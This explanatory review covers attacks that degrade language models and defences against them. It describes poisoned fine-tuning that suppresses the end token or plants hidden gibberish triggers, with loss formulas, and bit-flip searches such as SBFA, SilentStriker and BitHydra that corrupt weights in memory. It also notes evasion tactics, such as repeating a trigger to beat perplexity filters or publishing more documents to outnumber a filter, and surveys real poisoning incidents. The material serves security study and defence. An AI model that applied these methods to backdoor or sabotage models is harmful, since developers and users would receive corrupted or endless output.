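The researchers then sent GPT-4o 100 requests to repeat something a given number of times. A version fine-tuned on ten normal examples wrote 489 tokens on average. The poisoned version averaged exactly 16,384, the output limit, so every answer must have reached it. GPT-4o mini's average rose from 584 tokens to the same limit. The poisoned models repeated what the user asked for but ignored the requested number of times. On ordinary questions, the poisoned GPT-4o's answers stayed about as long as before, and a second model gave them the same quality score of 9.4 out of 10.

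Unlike the gibberish backdoors, this attack, called P-DoS, produces looping output and has no secret trigger, because any request for repetition sets it off. Most users seldom make such requests. The main threat is that someone offers the fine-tuned model to the public and then sends it requests that tie up the provider's computers.

Other kinds of example were less effective. When the single poisoned response was a long article, the fine-tuned model's responses averaged only 1,433 tokens, even on the request it had seen in training. When it was a long piece of code, they averaged 157. A model can continue a repeated phrase indefinitely by following a simple rule, but an article has no such rule to follow. The tests used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so they don't show how current models or fine-tuning services would handle such a file.

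Gao and colleagues also studied an attacker who trains a model and publishes it. This attacker controls the whole process, and can attach the behaviour to a hidden trigger that works with any question. The researchers poisoned 1% of the fine-tuning examples in different ways and measured average output, in tokens, when the trigger was present:

| Poisoned examples | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
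|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 117 | 153 | 125 |
| Normal answers, no end token | 135 | 107 | 152 | 2,843 |
| Repetition, no end token | 4,485 | 4,276 | 8,349 | 9,636 |
| No end token, plus penalty | 16,384 | 13,658 | 15,566 | 16,384 |

Leaving the end-of-sequence token out of normal answers had no effect on three of the four models. This makes sense, because an example that breaks off doesn't teach the model to continue. It only fails to teach the model to stop, and the other 99% of the examples do that. The most effective method adds a penalty to the training loss:

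$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DoS}} = \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i(\text{end}) + \mathcal{L}_2$$

$\mathcal{L}_2$ is the ordinary loss, *K* is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_i(\text{end})$ is the probability of stopping at position *i*. The logarithm becomes more negative as that probability shrinks, so training drives the probability towards zero. Engorgio uses a similar idea to search for a prompt, whereas this attack changes the model. On Llama-2-7B, a weight λ of 0.001 had no effect, but 0.01 was enough to produce 13,580 tokens.

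The same approach can stall *agents*, which are models that operate software. In one experiment, a trigger always made models write programs that never finish. These programs are valid code and may be only a few lines long, so a check for degenerate text would not catch them.

### Filtering the data

Developers could try to remove the poison before training. Of the defences discussed below, only ordinary post-training and the methods at the end of this section have been tested on gibberish backdoors. The other experiments used backdoors that made models insult users, refuse requests, comply with harmful ones or switch to another language.

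Random text should be the easiest poison to filter out, because it has very high perplexity. Zhang and colleagues expect that perplexity filters may catch it, but they don't test this. The 250-document result suggests that a filter wouldn't have to be perfect. If it removed 150 of the 250 documents, the remaining 100 would be too few. The attacker could respond by publishing more. Getting 250 documents past a filter that catches 90% would require publishing 2,500, or 25,000 if the filter catches 99%. Someone who can generate pages automatically could easily produce that many, although thousands of similar pages are easier to notice.

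Large-scale filters against toxic text can also remove what marginalised people write about their own experiences, as Zhang and colleagues note. Developers sometimes exempt sources they trust, which leaves gaps that an attacker would look for. OLMo's developers, for example, did not filter Wikipedia for toxicity.

A perplexity filter could miss a different poison, such as the repetitive response in P-DoS, which would have very low perplexity. Searching the data for gibberish would also fail to detect a more indirect method. According to Souly and colleagues, Wassim Bouaziz and colleagues showed in 2025 that optimised training text can teach a model a response to a secret prompt when neither the prompt nor the response appears in the data.

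### Does more clean training remove a backdoor?

If the poison gets through, the simplest remedy is to keep training on clean data, but the best evidence suggests this may not remove a gibberish backdoor. In the earlier pre-training study, the model was post-trained on thousands of coherent answers, and the backdoor still worked on up to 100% of prompts afterwards.

Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakens a backdoor, but the one they tested made a model switch from English to German rather than produce gibberish. They planted it in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model by resuming pre-training from a saved copy with poisoned data. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued with clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The trigger's success rate fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They had too few runs to explain the differences.

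Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to find. Right after heavy poisoning, the Pythia model sometimes reacted to strings that resembled the trigger, which gives a tester more chances to discover the backdoor. Further clean training quickly removed most of these false reactions, but the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly.

Souly and colleagues also imitated post-training by taking models backdoored to write German and fine-tuning them on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the full set cut it almost to zero in Pythia. These examples directly contradict the planted behaviour, but it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for gibberish, since every normal example already has a coherent answer.

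Results for other backdoors are mixed:

- Souly and colleagues placed the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. About 100,000 clean examples then removed the backdoor almost completely.
- Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, planted an insult in two small models. Fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples left the success rate between 95% and 100%, and DPO left it above 99%.
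- In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, though they had planted them by fine-tuning.

Differences in how the researchers planted the backdoors and how long they trained afterwards may explain much of this. But clean training has a general weakness. None of its examples contain the trigger, so the model can improve on all of them without changing what it does when the trigger appears.

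### Overwriting the response

A developer who knows the trigger can address this weakness. Li and colleagues added the trigger to ordinary questions, paired them with the correct answers, and fine-tuned the model on these examples. This reduced the success rate of the insult backdoor from nearly 100% to 0.02% or less, with little effect on the model's general knowledge.

Usually the developer doesn't know the trigger. The researchers' method for this case, SANDE, first builds a substitute:

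1. Place a short sequence of adjustable vectors, which they call a *parrot prompt*, in front of ordinary questions.
2. Keep the model's weights fixed and adjust the vectors until they make the model produce the planted response.
3. Keep the vectors fixed and fine-tune the model to give correct answers in spite of them.

The parrot prompt only has to affect the model in the same way as the real trigger, not resemble it. Training the model to ignore the parrot prompt also disabled the real trigger. Attack success rates fell to at most 0.34%. This worked even when the developer knew only the first token of the insult, but the training lowered scores on a set of science questions by up to 7 percentage points.

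SANDE would be hard to use unchanged against gibberish. Its second step needs a known target text, such as the opening of an insult that always begins the same way, and random responses have no common opening. A developer might instead adjust the vectors until they make the model give roughly equal probabilities to all tokens, but this would be a new method that needs testing.

### Planting decoys

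*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes a defence that does not require knowing the trigger or the response. The developer adds backdoors during fine-tuning, hoping the model will handle them and the attacker's backdoor in the same way internally. Removing the added backdoors should then also disable the attacker's.

They used four decoy triggers, each in 1% of the examples, and paired each with its own short sequence of random words. Afterwards they fine-tuned the model on 128 clean examples and versions of them with the decoy triggers added. The loss was:

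$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{p(y \mid x_d)}{p(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)$$

The first term preserves the normal answer *y* to a normal question *x*. In the second term, $x_d$ is the question with a decoy trigger and $y_d$ is the decoy's random words. The function σ converts the ratio to a number below 1 that rises as the ratio rises, so training favours the normal answer over the random words. Kim and Lee set λ to 0.1.

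The defence targeted attacks that made models rude or made them refuse. In Llama-2-7B, rudeness backdoors with four kinds of trigger had worked on 84% to 96% of prompts, and the defence reduced this to less than 1%. Fine-tuning on the 128 clean examples alone left three of the four backdoors working on more than 80% of prompts. The defence was equally effective on Qwen3-8B, but the model then followed 77% to 81% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 90% for an unpoisoned model. The attack itself caused some of that loss.

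The decoys themselves produce a kind of gibberish, so the method might work especially well against a gibberish backdoor, but Kim and Lee's experiments don't settle whether it does. They chose random words so that the decoys wouldn't depend on knowing the attack. The developer has to add the decoys during fine-tuning, so any finished model would need retraining. The attackers in these tests poisoned the fine-tuning data, so the results don't show whether decoys work against a backdoor planted during pre-training.

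### Getting the model to name its trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested their defence on gibberish responses. They trained a backdoored model to produce its own trigger, which the developer can then overwrite.

Asking the model directly doesn't work. A model that has learned that a trigger leads to gibberish usually can't say what leads to gibberish, a limitation known as the *reversal curse*. The method therefore trains it in two steps. In the first, the researchers fine-tune the model on its training examples in reverse order, with the response first and the question after it. In the second, they use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes many attempts and training favours the ones that score well:

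1. The prompt explains what a backdoor is, describes the suspected effect and asks the model to propose a trigger.
2. The software adds each proposed trigger to ten ordinary prompts and checks how often gibberish results.
3. Proposals that work better than others in their group become more likely in later attempts.
4. The software saves promising proposals and reuses them, because early successes are too rare to teach the model much.

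The score for a proposal is $\tfrac{1}{2}(S + S \cdot L)$, where *S* is the share of the ten prompts on which it works and *L* is a bonus for brevity. A five-token proposal has an *L* of 0.9, so it scores 0.76 if it works on eight of the ten prompts. A proposal that works on none of them scores zero, however short it is.

To test gibberish responses, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 examples, 1,000 of which paired the trigger with a random response. The trigger was one character repeated ten times. The model eventually generated the same character repeated five times as a candidate trigger, which was enough to cause gibberish. The researchers then retrained the model on the original data mixed with prompts containing the most promising candidates, paired with normal answers. The table compares this method with other ways of removing the same backdoor. MMLU-Pro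 is a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Defence | Gibberish when triggered | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40% |
| Retraining on triggers from a gradient search | 100% | 41% |
| Retraining on triggers proposed after the first step only | 100% | 41% |
| BEEAR | 2% | 12% |
| Full method | 4.5% | 39% |

BEEAR looks for a disturbance in the model's internal vectors that has the same effect as the trigger, and trains the model to resist it. It removed slightly more gibberish than the full method, but MMLU-Pro fell to about the level of random guessing, so the repaired model was nearly useless for such questions. (Model editing against toxicity can do similar hidden damage, as a later section explains.)

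The other option is to leave the backdoor in place and block prompts that contain the trigger. Shen and colleagues gave their recovered triggers to a second model, which checked incoming prompts for them. It correctly classified 89% of a test set split evenly between clean and triggered prompts. Another method, BEAT, did slightly better on this backdoor, at 92.5%. BEAT attaches each incoming prompt to a harmful request that the model normally refuses and checks whether the response changes. A gibberish trigger would presumably replace the refusal with nonsense, which is easy to detect.

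ONION, an older method, did no better than chance. It deletes each word or token in turn and flags the prompt if the perplexity drops sharply. This suits a single odd word, and in Kim and Lee's tests it cut the success rate of a one-word trigger in Llama-2-7B from 84% to 29%. When the trigger is ten copies of one character, deleting one copy leaves nine, so the perplexity probably changes little. An attacker can therefore defeat this kind of filter by repeating the trigger.

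The full method worked well on gibberish, but the developer has to suspect gibberish in particular, because the scoring depends on recognising the effect. Reinforcement learning also takes much more compute than most other defences. The first step, which the researchers found essential, requires the poisoned training data. A developer who has that data could probably use a simple perplexity check to find 1,000 random responses among 10,000 examples, then retrain without them. The method would be more valuable against a backdoor from pre-training, where a few hundred poisoned documents could be hidden among billions of others, but the researchers tested it only on backdoors from fine-tuning.

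## How can changing a few stored bits ruin a model's output?

Poisoning changes a model's weights through training, but an attacker can also change a finished model's weights directly in a computer's memory. In a *bit-flip attack*, the attacker turns a few chosen 0s into 1s, or 1s into 0s. An 8-billion-parameter model has at least 64 billion bits in the formats most of these studies use, yet researchers have found that flipping a single well-chosen bit can make such a model fail every question in a test. The damage needs no trigger, but reloading clean weights removes it.

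### How a computer stores a weight

Many models use a 16-bit format called *bfloat16*, or BF16. One bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent *E* and seven give a fraction *M*:

$$w = (-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{E-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{M}{128}\right)$$

The number 0.5 has *E* = 126 and *M* = 0. The effect of a flip depends enormously on which bit it hits:

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
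|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The last flip changes *E* from 126 to 254, so the weight becomes $2^{127}$. Almost all weights in a trained model are smaller than 1, and the same flip multiplies each of them by $2^{128}$. (Between 1 and 2, it produces infinity or an invalid number.)

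Developers often *quantize* a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. In the INT8 format, each weight is a whole number from −128 to 127, multiplied by a scale that many weights share. With a scale of 0.001, the integer 50 stands for 0.05. The top bit counts for −128, so flipping it turns 50 into −78 and the weight into −0.078. Because developers set the scale so that the largest weight just fits, no flip can push a weight far outside the normal range.

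### How one bad weight spreads

Suppose the damaged BF16 weight belongs to a feed-forward network. The error then spreads like this:

1. The network multiplies the weight by one entry of a token's vector. If the entry is 0.3, the product is about 5 × 10³⁷, and the other terms in the sum no longer matter.
2. The network adds the result to the residual stream, which now has one gigantic entry.
3. Before the next layer, a normalisation step divides the vector by its typical size, which it computes by squaring the entries. The square is too large for 32-bit arithmetic and becomes infinity. Dividing by infinity sets every ordinary entry to zero, and later steps may produce invalid numbers.
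4. Every other token passes through the same weight, including each token the model generates. Attention heads also bring in information from the damaged vectors of earlier tokens.

A much smaller error can still remove most of the prompt's influence. If one entry in a vector of 4,096 is 10,000 and the rest are about 1, normalisation scales the large entry to 64 and the others to about 0.006. Later layers then receive nearly the same vector whatever the user asked.

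Even an INT8 bit flip can have a large effect if the weight multiplies an unusually large input value. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) traced several collapses of OPT-125M, a small model, to weights that all multiplied the same input value. That value was about 6, while its neighbours were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2, so an error in one of those weights had at least 30 times the usual effect.

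Few bits can ruin a model's output when flipped, so an attacker who wants to do it with a handful of flips has to find the right ones. Liu and Chen flipped three in every 10,000 weight bits at random, or roughly 200,000 flips in a model of this size. Perplexity on ordinary text stayed at or below 100 in 474 of 500 trials. In the other 26 it was higher, reaching 6,442 in one trial.

### What the attacker needs

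Main memory stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program rapidly and repeatedly accesses one row. This makes charge leak from cells in neighbouring rows, and some of their bits flip. The program doesn't need permission to write to those rows, so it can corrupt data that belongs to someone else.

The attacker usually has to run code on the victim's machine, for instance as another customer on a shared cloud server or through an app on a phone, although an attack called Nethammer can flip bits over a network without doing so. The attacker also needs the model's weights to work out which bits to flip. This is easy for open models. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits*, point out that attackers can identify which open model a service uses from a few exchanges, then download it and search their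 own copy. They need to reach the victim's machine only to flip the bits. Models with secret weights are much harder to attack this way.

Finally, the chosen bit has to be in a memory cell that will flip. Attackers can influence this by exploiting how operating systems place files in memory. *BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, which corrupts the system's temporary copy of the weights file. The victim's software then loads the damaged copy, while the file on disk remains intact.

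### Total collapse

*AttentionBreaker* (2024), by Sanjay Das and colleagues, uses a search algorithm called GenBFA to find damaging bit flips. Three flips in an INT8 version of LLaMA-3-8B cut its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 67% to zero and raised its perplexity from 12.6 to about 470,000. Earlier methods recomputed gradients after every flip, which takes too much memory in large models. GenBFA first shortlists sensitive weights, then runs an evolutionary search that recombines and alters sets of flips and keeps the most damaging.

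Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, needed only one flip. They also required the altered weight to stay between the smallest and largest weights already in its layer, so that a check for extreme values would miss it. Their score for each weight is:

$$\text{score} = |g| \times \max_b |\Delta w_b|$$

Here *g* is the gradient for that weight, and $\Delta w_b$ is the change from flipping bit *b*. Only flips that keep the weight within its layer's range count. If a layer's weights run from −1 to 1, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 is not allowed. Flipping its sign bit is allowed and changes the weight by 1, so the score is |*g*|.

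The search skips weights whose gradients are too small to produce a high score. For Qwen3-14B, this cut the number of scores to compute from 14.8 billion to 15,569. The software then tests the 100 best candidates on real questions. The whole search took about 18 minutes on one graphics processor.

Guo and colleagues tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU and on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. In BF16, flipping one bit reduced accuracy to zero in all 14 combinations of model and task. Random guessing would score about 25% on MMLU and 50% on the reviews, so zero accuracy suggests the models had stopped giving valid answers. In a later paper, the same team describes the typical output after such attacks as nonsensical or obviously corrupted.

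The damage varies by task, though. A bit flip chosen with MMLU cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 62% to zero on school mathematics problems, but from 83% to 41% on easy science questions, which is still better than guessing among four options. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) reports that flips selected on language models also cut accuracy by at least half in image-reading models built on them, without a new search.

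### Wrong answers that read well

An operator who sees pages of symbols will suspect a fault and reload the model, so Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SilentStriker*, regard gibberish as a weakness in an attack. They argue that checking billions of weights takes a lot of computation, so defenders watch the output instead, where nonsense is easy to spot. Fluent wrong answers are harder to notice because they look like ordinary mistakes.

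The usual way to damage a model is to raise its loss on correct text. But perplexity is the exponential of that loss, so the same change makes the output less natural. SilentStriker avoids the conflict by targeting only the words that carry the answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t \in K} p_i(t)\right)^2 + \mathrm{PPL}$$

*K* is the set of key tokens in the model's original answer, *N* is the answer's length and $p_i(t)$ is the probability of token *t* at position *i*. For "The library opens at nine", the key tokens would be "library", "opens" and "nine". Lowering the first term makes these tokens unlikely, while the second term keeps perplexity low.

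The search tries ten flips in each part of the model, undoes them, and then applies the set that worked best. It repeats this until it has made 50 flips in an INT8 model or 100 in an FP4 (4-bit) model. Two simple questions were enough to guide it. The table shows results for INT8 versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 50 flips in every row except the first. Accuracy is measured on school mathematics problems, and GPT-4o graded naturalness from 0 to 100.

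| Attack | Accuracy | Naturalness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 66.0 | 19.5 |
| GenBFA | 0% | 0 | 550,000 |
| SilentStriker | 7.6% | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| SilentStriker without the perplexity term | 0% | 8.5 | 22,000 |
| SilentStriker without the key-token term | 63.1% | 65.2 | 14.1 |

The last two rows show the trade-off between damage and stealth. The attack ruins both the answers and the language if the perplexity term is removed, and does hardly any harm if the key-token term is removed.

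The naturalness scores probably overstate how natural the attacked models' output is. Xu, Peng and colleagues told GPT-4o to score as generously as possible and to ignore whether the text was coherent. Under their rules, a meaningless sentence could score between 60 and 80. In one case, an attacked model answered a question about relativity with a vague remark about some paragraphs being complicated. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, naturalness on the mathematics problems fell substantially, from 91 to 61.

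The attack is also hard to notice only for someone who judges the output by its fluency. An operator could detect it by regularly asking the model 20 mathematics problems with known answers. The healthy Llama model would get about 13 right, and the attacked one only one or two.

Other bit-flip attacks cause even less general damage. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) uses fewer than 50 flips to make a model answer a chosen question falsely, with little effect on its answers to other questions. A test of general ability would probably miss this, but the false answer is fluent, not degenerate.

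### Answers that do not end

BitHydra, an attack by Yan, Li and colleagues, keeps a model from ending its answer. Like Engorgio, it minimises the total probability of the end-of-sequence token over the answer, but it changes the model's weights rather than the prompt.

A model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final internal vector by that token's row of weights, then converts the scores to probabilities. BitHydra alters only the row for the end-of-sequence token. Suppose that token scores 5, the best alternative scores 3, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The probability of ending is then 88%. If flipping a bit lowers one weight in the row by 0.2, and that weight multiplies an entry of 40, the end-of-sequence score drops by 8 to −3 and the probability of ending falls to about 0.25%.

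To find the bits, the software first treats them as adjustable numbers between 0 and 1 so it can use gradients. It then tries the most promising flips one at a time and keeps the one that produces the longest answers. Limiting the search to one row requires much less computation and prevents the crashes and garbled symbols that Yan, Li and colleagues often got when they flipped bits throughout a model.

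They tested ten INT8 models with 1.5 to 16 billion parameters, on 100 ordinary prompts and with a limit of 2,048 tokens. One to four flips pushed at least 90% of answers to the limit in every model. Some of the results were:

| Model | Flips | Average length before | Average length after | Answers at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 260 | 2,048 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 265 | 2,013 | 98% |
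| Mistral-7B | 2 | 250 | 2,033 | 99% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2 | 215 | 1,874 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 4 | 384 | 2,034 | 99% |

More random sampling weakens the attack somewhat. At a temperature of 1, the share for Llama-3-8B fell to 71%.

The attacked models seem to degenerate into repetition in the examples given by Yan, Li and colleagues, who nevertheless say the models remain fluent and show no obvious degeneration. One model repeated the same praise of Paris, another kept exchanging good wishes with itself, and a third listed the same countries again and again. Such repetition is to be expected because the flip doesn't change the model's preferences among the other tokens. A model that has finished its answer therefore has to write something else, and self-reinforcement can then turn that into a loop.

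The measures behind the claim can't detect loops. One counts grammatical errors per word, and the other estimates readability from the length of words and sentences. An error-free sentence gets the same two scores whether it appears once or 100 times. The paper doesn't report a loop rate, so we can't tell how many of the long answers were loops.

### From simulation to real memory

In the experiments on SBFA, SilentStriker and BitHydra, researchers changed the chosen bits in software and measured what happened. The papers don't report using Rowhammer on memory that held a language model. Their results therefore show how much damage particular flips would do, but not how often an attacker could make them.

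*TFL* summarises evidence from other studies that Rowhammer works on real machines. Many systems with DDR4 memory refresh rows next to heavily used ones, and some also use error-correcting codes. The TRRespass and ECCploit attacks got past these protections. On the newer DDR5 memory, the ZenHammer attack succeeded on only one of ten modules, but a later attack, Phoenix, caused flips reliably. According to Yan, Li and colleagues, researchers have also flipped bits in the memory of graphics processors, which large models usually run on.

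The number of flips matters more on real hardware than in a simulation. Suppose an attacker can't choose where the weights are placed, and each bit has a 1% chance of being in a cell that will flip as needed. An attack that needs 50 particular bits would then practically never work. But Guo and colleagues found 40 bits in Qwen3-14B, any one of which could ruin its MMLU accuracy, and the chance that at least one of them is usable would be about 33%. Attackers who can influence placement would do better, but SilentStriker's 50 flips would still be far harder to carry out than SBFA's one.

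Models whose parts are regularly moved in and out of memory may be harder still. For this reason, Xu, Peng and colleagues mention *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token, as an open question.

### Error correction and checksums

Error-correcting memory typically stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data, so it needs 12.5% more capacity. It can correct one wrong bit in each group and detect two, but it may miss three or more. It would therefore correct SBFA's single flip, so an attacker would have to flip several bits in the same group. Xu, Peng and colleagues target phones and similar devices, which often lack this protection because of its cost.

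A *checksum* is a short number computed from all the weights, which changes if any of them do. Because the damage occurs in memory, the software has to recompute the checksum from the weights in use, not just from the file on disk, and compare it with a protected copy of the original checksum. If they differ, it must reload the weights from a verified file, not from a temporary copy that may also be corrupt.

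A checksum of the weights would detect both SilentStriker, which keeps the model's text fluent, and SBFA, which keeps the weights looking normal. Xu, Peng and colleagues dismiss such checks because of their prohibitive overhead, but give no figures. They may be right about a check before every token, but an occasional check should add much less overhead, because a model that serves one user already reads nearly all its weights for each token. An 8-billion-parameter INT8 model takes up about 8 gigabytes. A device that reads 50 gigabytes per second could scan it in 0.16 seconds, so a scan every minute would take about 0.3% of its time, if computing the checksum keeps up with reading. Users could still receive up to a minute of bad output between scans.

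### Limiting the damage of a flip

Most other defences try to make bit flips less harmful. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that researchers designed the earlier ones mainly to protect image classifiers or to counter attacks that only lower accuracy.

A range limit resets any weight that falls outside its layer's original minimum and maximum. It would reset a weight of 1.7 × 10³⁸, but SBFA is designed to keep the weights it changes within the range. The limit also did little against BitHydra. The share of answers that reached the maximum length stayed at 100% in Llama-3-8B and 98% in Qwen1.5-1.8B, and fell from 99% to 79% in DeepSeek-R1-8B. Fine-tuning the models to move their vulnerable bits left the share between 81% and 94%.

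Guarding only the most vulnerable part of a model doesn't work well either. Guo and colleagues excluded from their search the component of Llama-3.1-8B with the most critical bits, and still found 18 single-bit flips elsewhere that each ruined the model's accuracy.

Quantization gives limited protection. When Guo and colleagues attacked only INT8 weights, one bit flip was enough to ruin the output in 11 of 14 cases, compared with all 14 in BF16. But the software they used leaves a few small groups of weights in a floating-point format, and when the search included these, one flip was enough in every case. The scales that quantized weights share are another weak point, because changing one scale alters many weights at once.

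Attackers can get around the apparent protection of the FP4 format by choosing different bits to flip. Flipping the top bit of each chosen weight works well in INT8, but 500 such flips had no noticeable effect on an FP4 model. When Xu, Peng and colleagues instead flipped whichever bit changed each weight most, 40 flips were enough to degrade the model's output.

Liu and Chen's defence, Rotated Robustness, reduces the unusually large entries that amplify errors. It relies on a *rotation*, a matrix *Q* that mixes a vector's entries without changing its length. Applying matching rotations to a layer's input *X* and its weights *W* leaves the result unchanged, apart from rounding:

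$$XW = (XQ)(Q^{\top}W)$$

A simple rotation of two entries turns (6, 0) into about (4.2, 4.2). Spreading the 6 evenly over all 768 entries of OPT-125M's vector would leave only about 0.2 in each, so no single weight would have such a strong effect. To save time, the actual method mixes the most sensitive entries more thoroughly than the others.

In tests on eight INT8 models, Liu and Chen used a gradient search to attack the rotated weights directly. The protected models withstood at least as many flips as models with any rival defence before their perplexity passed 100. Random flips caused no collapses in 1,000 trials. An attacker who knew the defence in full needed thousands of flips to reproduce a failure that had previously taken one. The defence added less than 0.6% to storage, 5% to 14% to the time to read a prompt, and 0.5% to 10% to the time to generate each token.

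Rotated Robustness protects only the main INT8 weight matrices, so an attacker could target the shared scales or the normalisation weights instead. Perplexity is a poor test for attacks like BitHydra, because a model whose only fault is that it doesn't stop generating can still predict ordinary text almost as well as before.

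## Has anyone degraded a deployed model outside the laboratory?

No public evidence shows that an attack has measurably lowered the general quality of a commercial model. Researchers have made commercial services loop in tests, and pranksters have got search assistants to repeat false stories. Campaigners publish junk in the hope of spoiling future models, but nobody has shown that this works. The best-known case of a deployed model writing gibberish to its users did not involve an attacker.

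News coverage tends to use "poisoning" for three different outcomes, and evidence for one is of little use in assessing the others. A model trained on enough bad text may become worse in general. A backdoored model works normally until a trigger makes it produce gibberish. A search assistant can repeat a falsehood from a web page even though nobody has tampered with its model.

### ChatGPT's gibberish in February 2024

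On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with nonsense. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT goes off the rails with gibberish answers* (2024) reports that some answers mixed Spanish and English unintelligibly, while others contained made-up words or repeated the same phrase. Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) also mentions incomplete sentences.

In its incident report, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI attributed the problem to a change meant to improve the service, which introduced a bug in the step that picks tokens. Models handle tokens as numbers, and on some configurations of graphics processors the software calculated slightly wrong numbers, which stood for the wrong words. Each wrong token probably made the ones after it worse.

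OpenAI identified the problem seven minutes after announcing an investigation, and declared the service normal about seven and a half hours after that announcement. It published the cause about 18 hours later. The repair was probably quick because the fault was in the software that ran the model. If the fault had been in what the model learned, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

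The failure was also easy to notice because it affected many users at once and the text was obviously broken. A backdoor with a rare trigger would cause far fewer complaints. But users who saw the gibberish couldn't tell whether a bug or an attack had caused it, and the public knows the cause only because OpenAI explained it.

### A false death in a search answer

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI falsely told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit community whose members post absurd falsehoods for AI systems to pick up. One post claims that vanilla soy lattes are legally three-bean soup, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. The community started in January 2026 and had about 46,000 followers by August. A Reddit spokesperson said in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI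 systems* (2026) that the company has taken no action against the community because it considers the posts "clearly satire".

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) dates the false answer to 25 June. The answer cited an unrelated ABC News report and an article from a site called WKNA49, which had presented the Reddit story as news. DuckDuckGo fixed the result and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" its Search Assist tool.

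The simplest explanation is that DuckDuckGo's Search Assist found the false article and summarised it. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist scans the web for relevant pages and writes a short answer from what it finds. The supposed death was less than three weeks old, and the answer linked to the false article. The answer was fluent but false, and the model itself may have been working as intended. The AdNews headline and the title of OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry in another incident database, both suggest instead that the prank damaged a model.

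Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* contains a similar mix-up. It quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their hot-dog eating, with the journalist in first place. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. Developers don't normally retrain their models overnight, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching the web rather than learning the claim in training.

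Falsehoods can also enter a model through training, but the evidence comes from experiments. AIhub describes one in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models made more harmful medical errors but scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, aims to make models worse in general. It asks website owners to add hidden links that lead *crawlers*, the programs that collect text from the web, to a practically endless supply of bad training data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the project's website, which calls machine intelligence a threat to humanity and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous source told the technology news site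 The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies.

The Poison Fountain data consists of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* describes the errors as subtle. This should make the code harder to filter out than random text, because a program with one wrong comparison looks almost the same as a correct program and would have nearly the same perplexity.

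The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* reports that the project was inspired by the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. That finding doesn't support the plan very well, because faulty code without a trigger competes with all the correct code that does the same job. If a model learns from 250 programs with a certain mistake and 250,000 that get the same step right, it should give the mistake a probability of only about 0.1%. So the share of bad examples probably matters much more here than it does for a backdoor.

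If the project did succeed, the damaged models would write plausible programs with more bugs. That would be a serious loss of quality, but the output would not be gibberish or text repeated in a loop.

It is also unclear how much of this data crawlers collect, or how much developers remove before training. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for forum software, adds hidden links to the project's material. By default, it also lists those pages in robots.txt, the file websites use to ask crawlers to avoid certain pages, so only crawlers that ignore the request would collect the bad code.

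### Traps for crawlers

Other tools feed crawlers junk pages, but many of their users mainly want to protect a website. Nepenthes, released in January 2025 by a pseudonymous programmer, Aaron B., generates pages full of random links that lead only to more such pages. A crawler that follows every link can stay there indefinitely. Nepenthes also serves the pages slowly to waste the crawler's time. According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, website owners can use the flood of false addresses to hide their real pages, or set the trap just to waste AI companies' resources.

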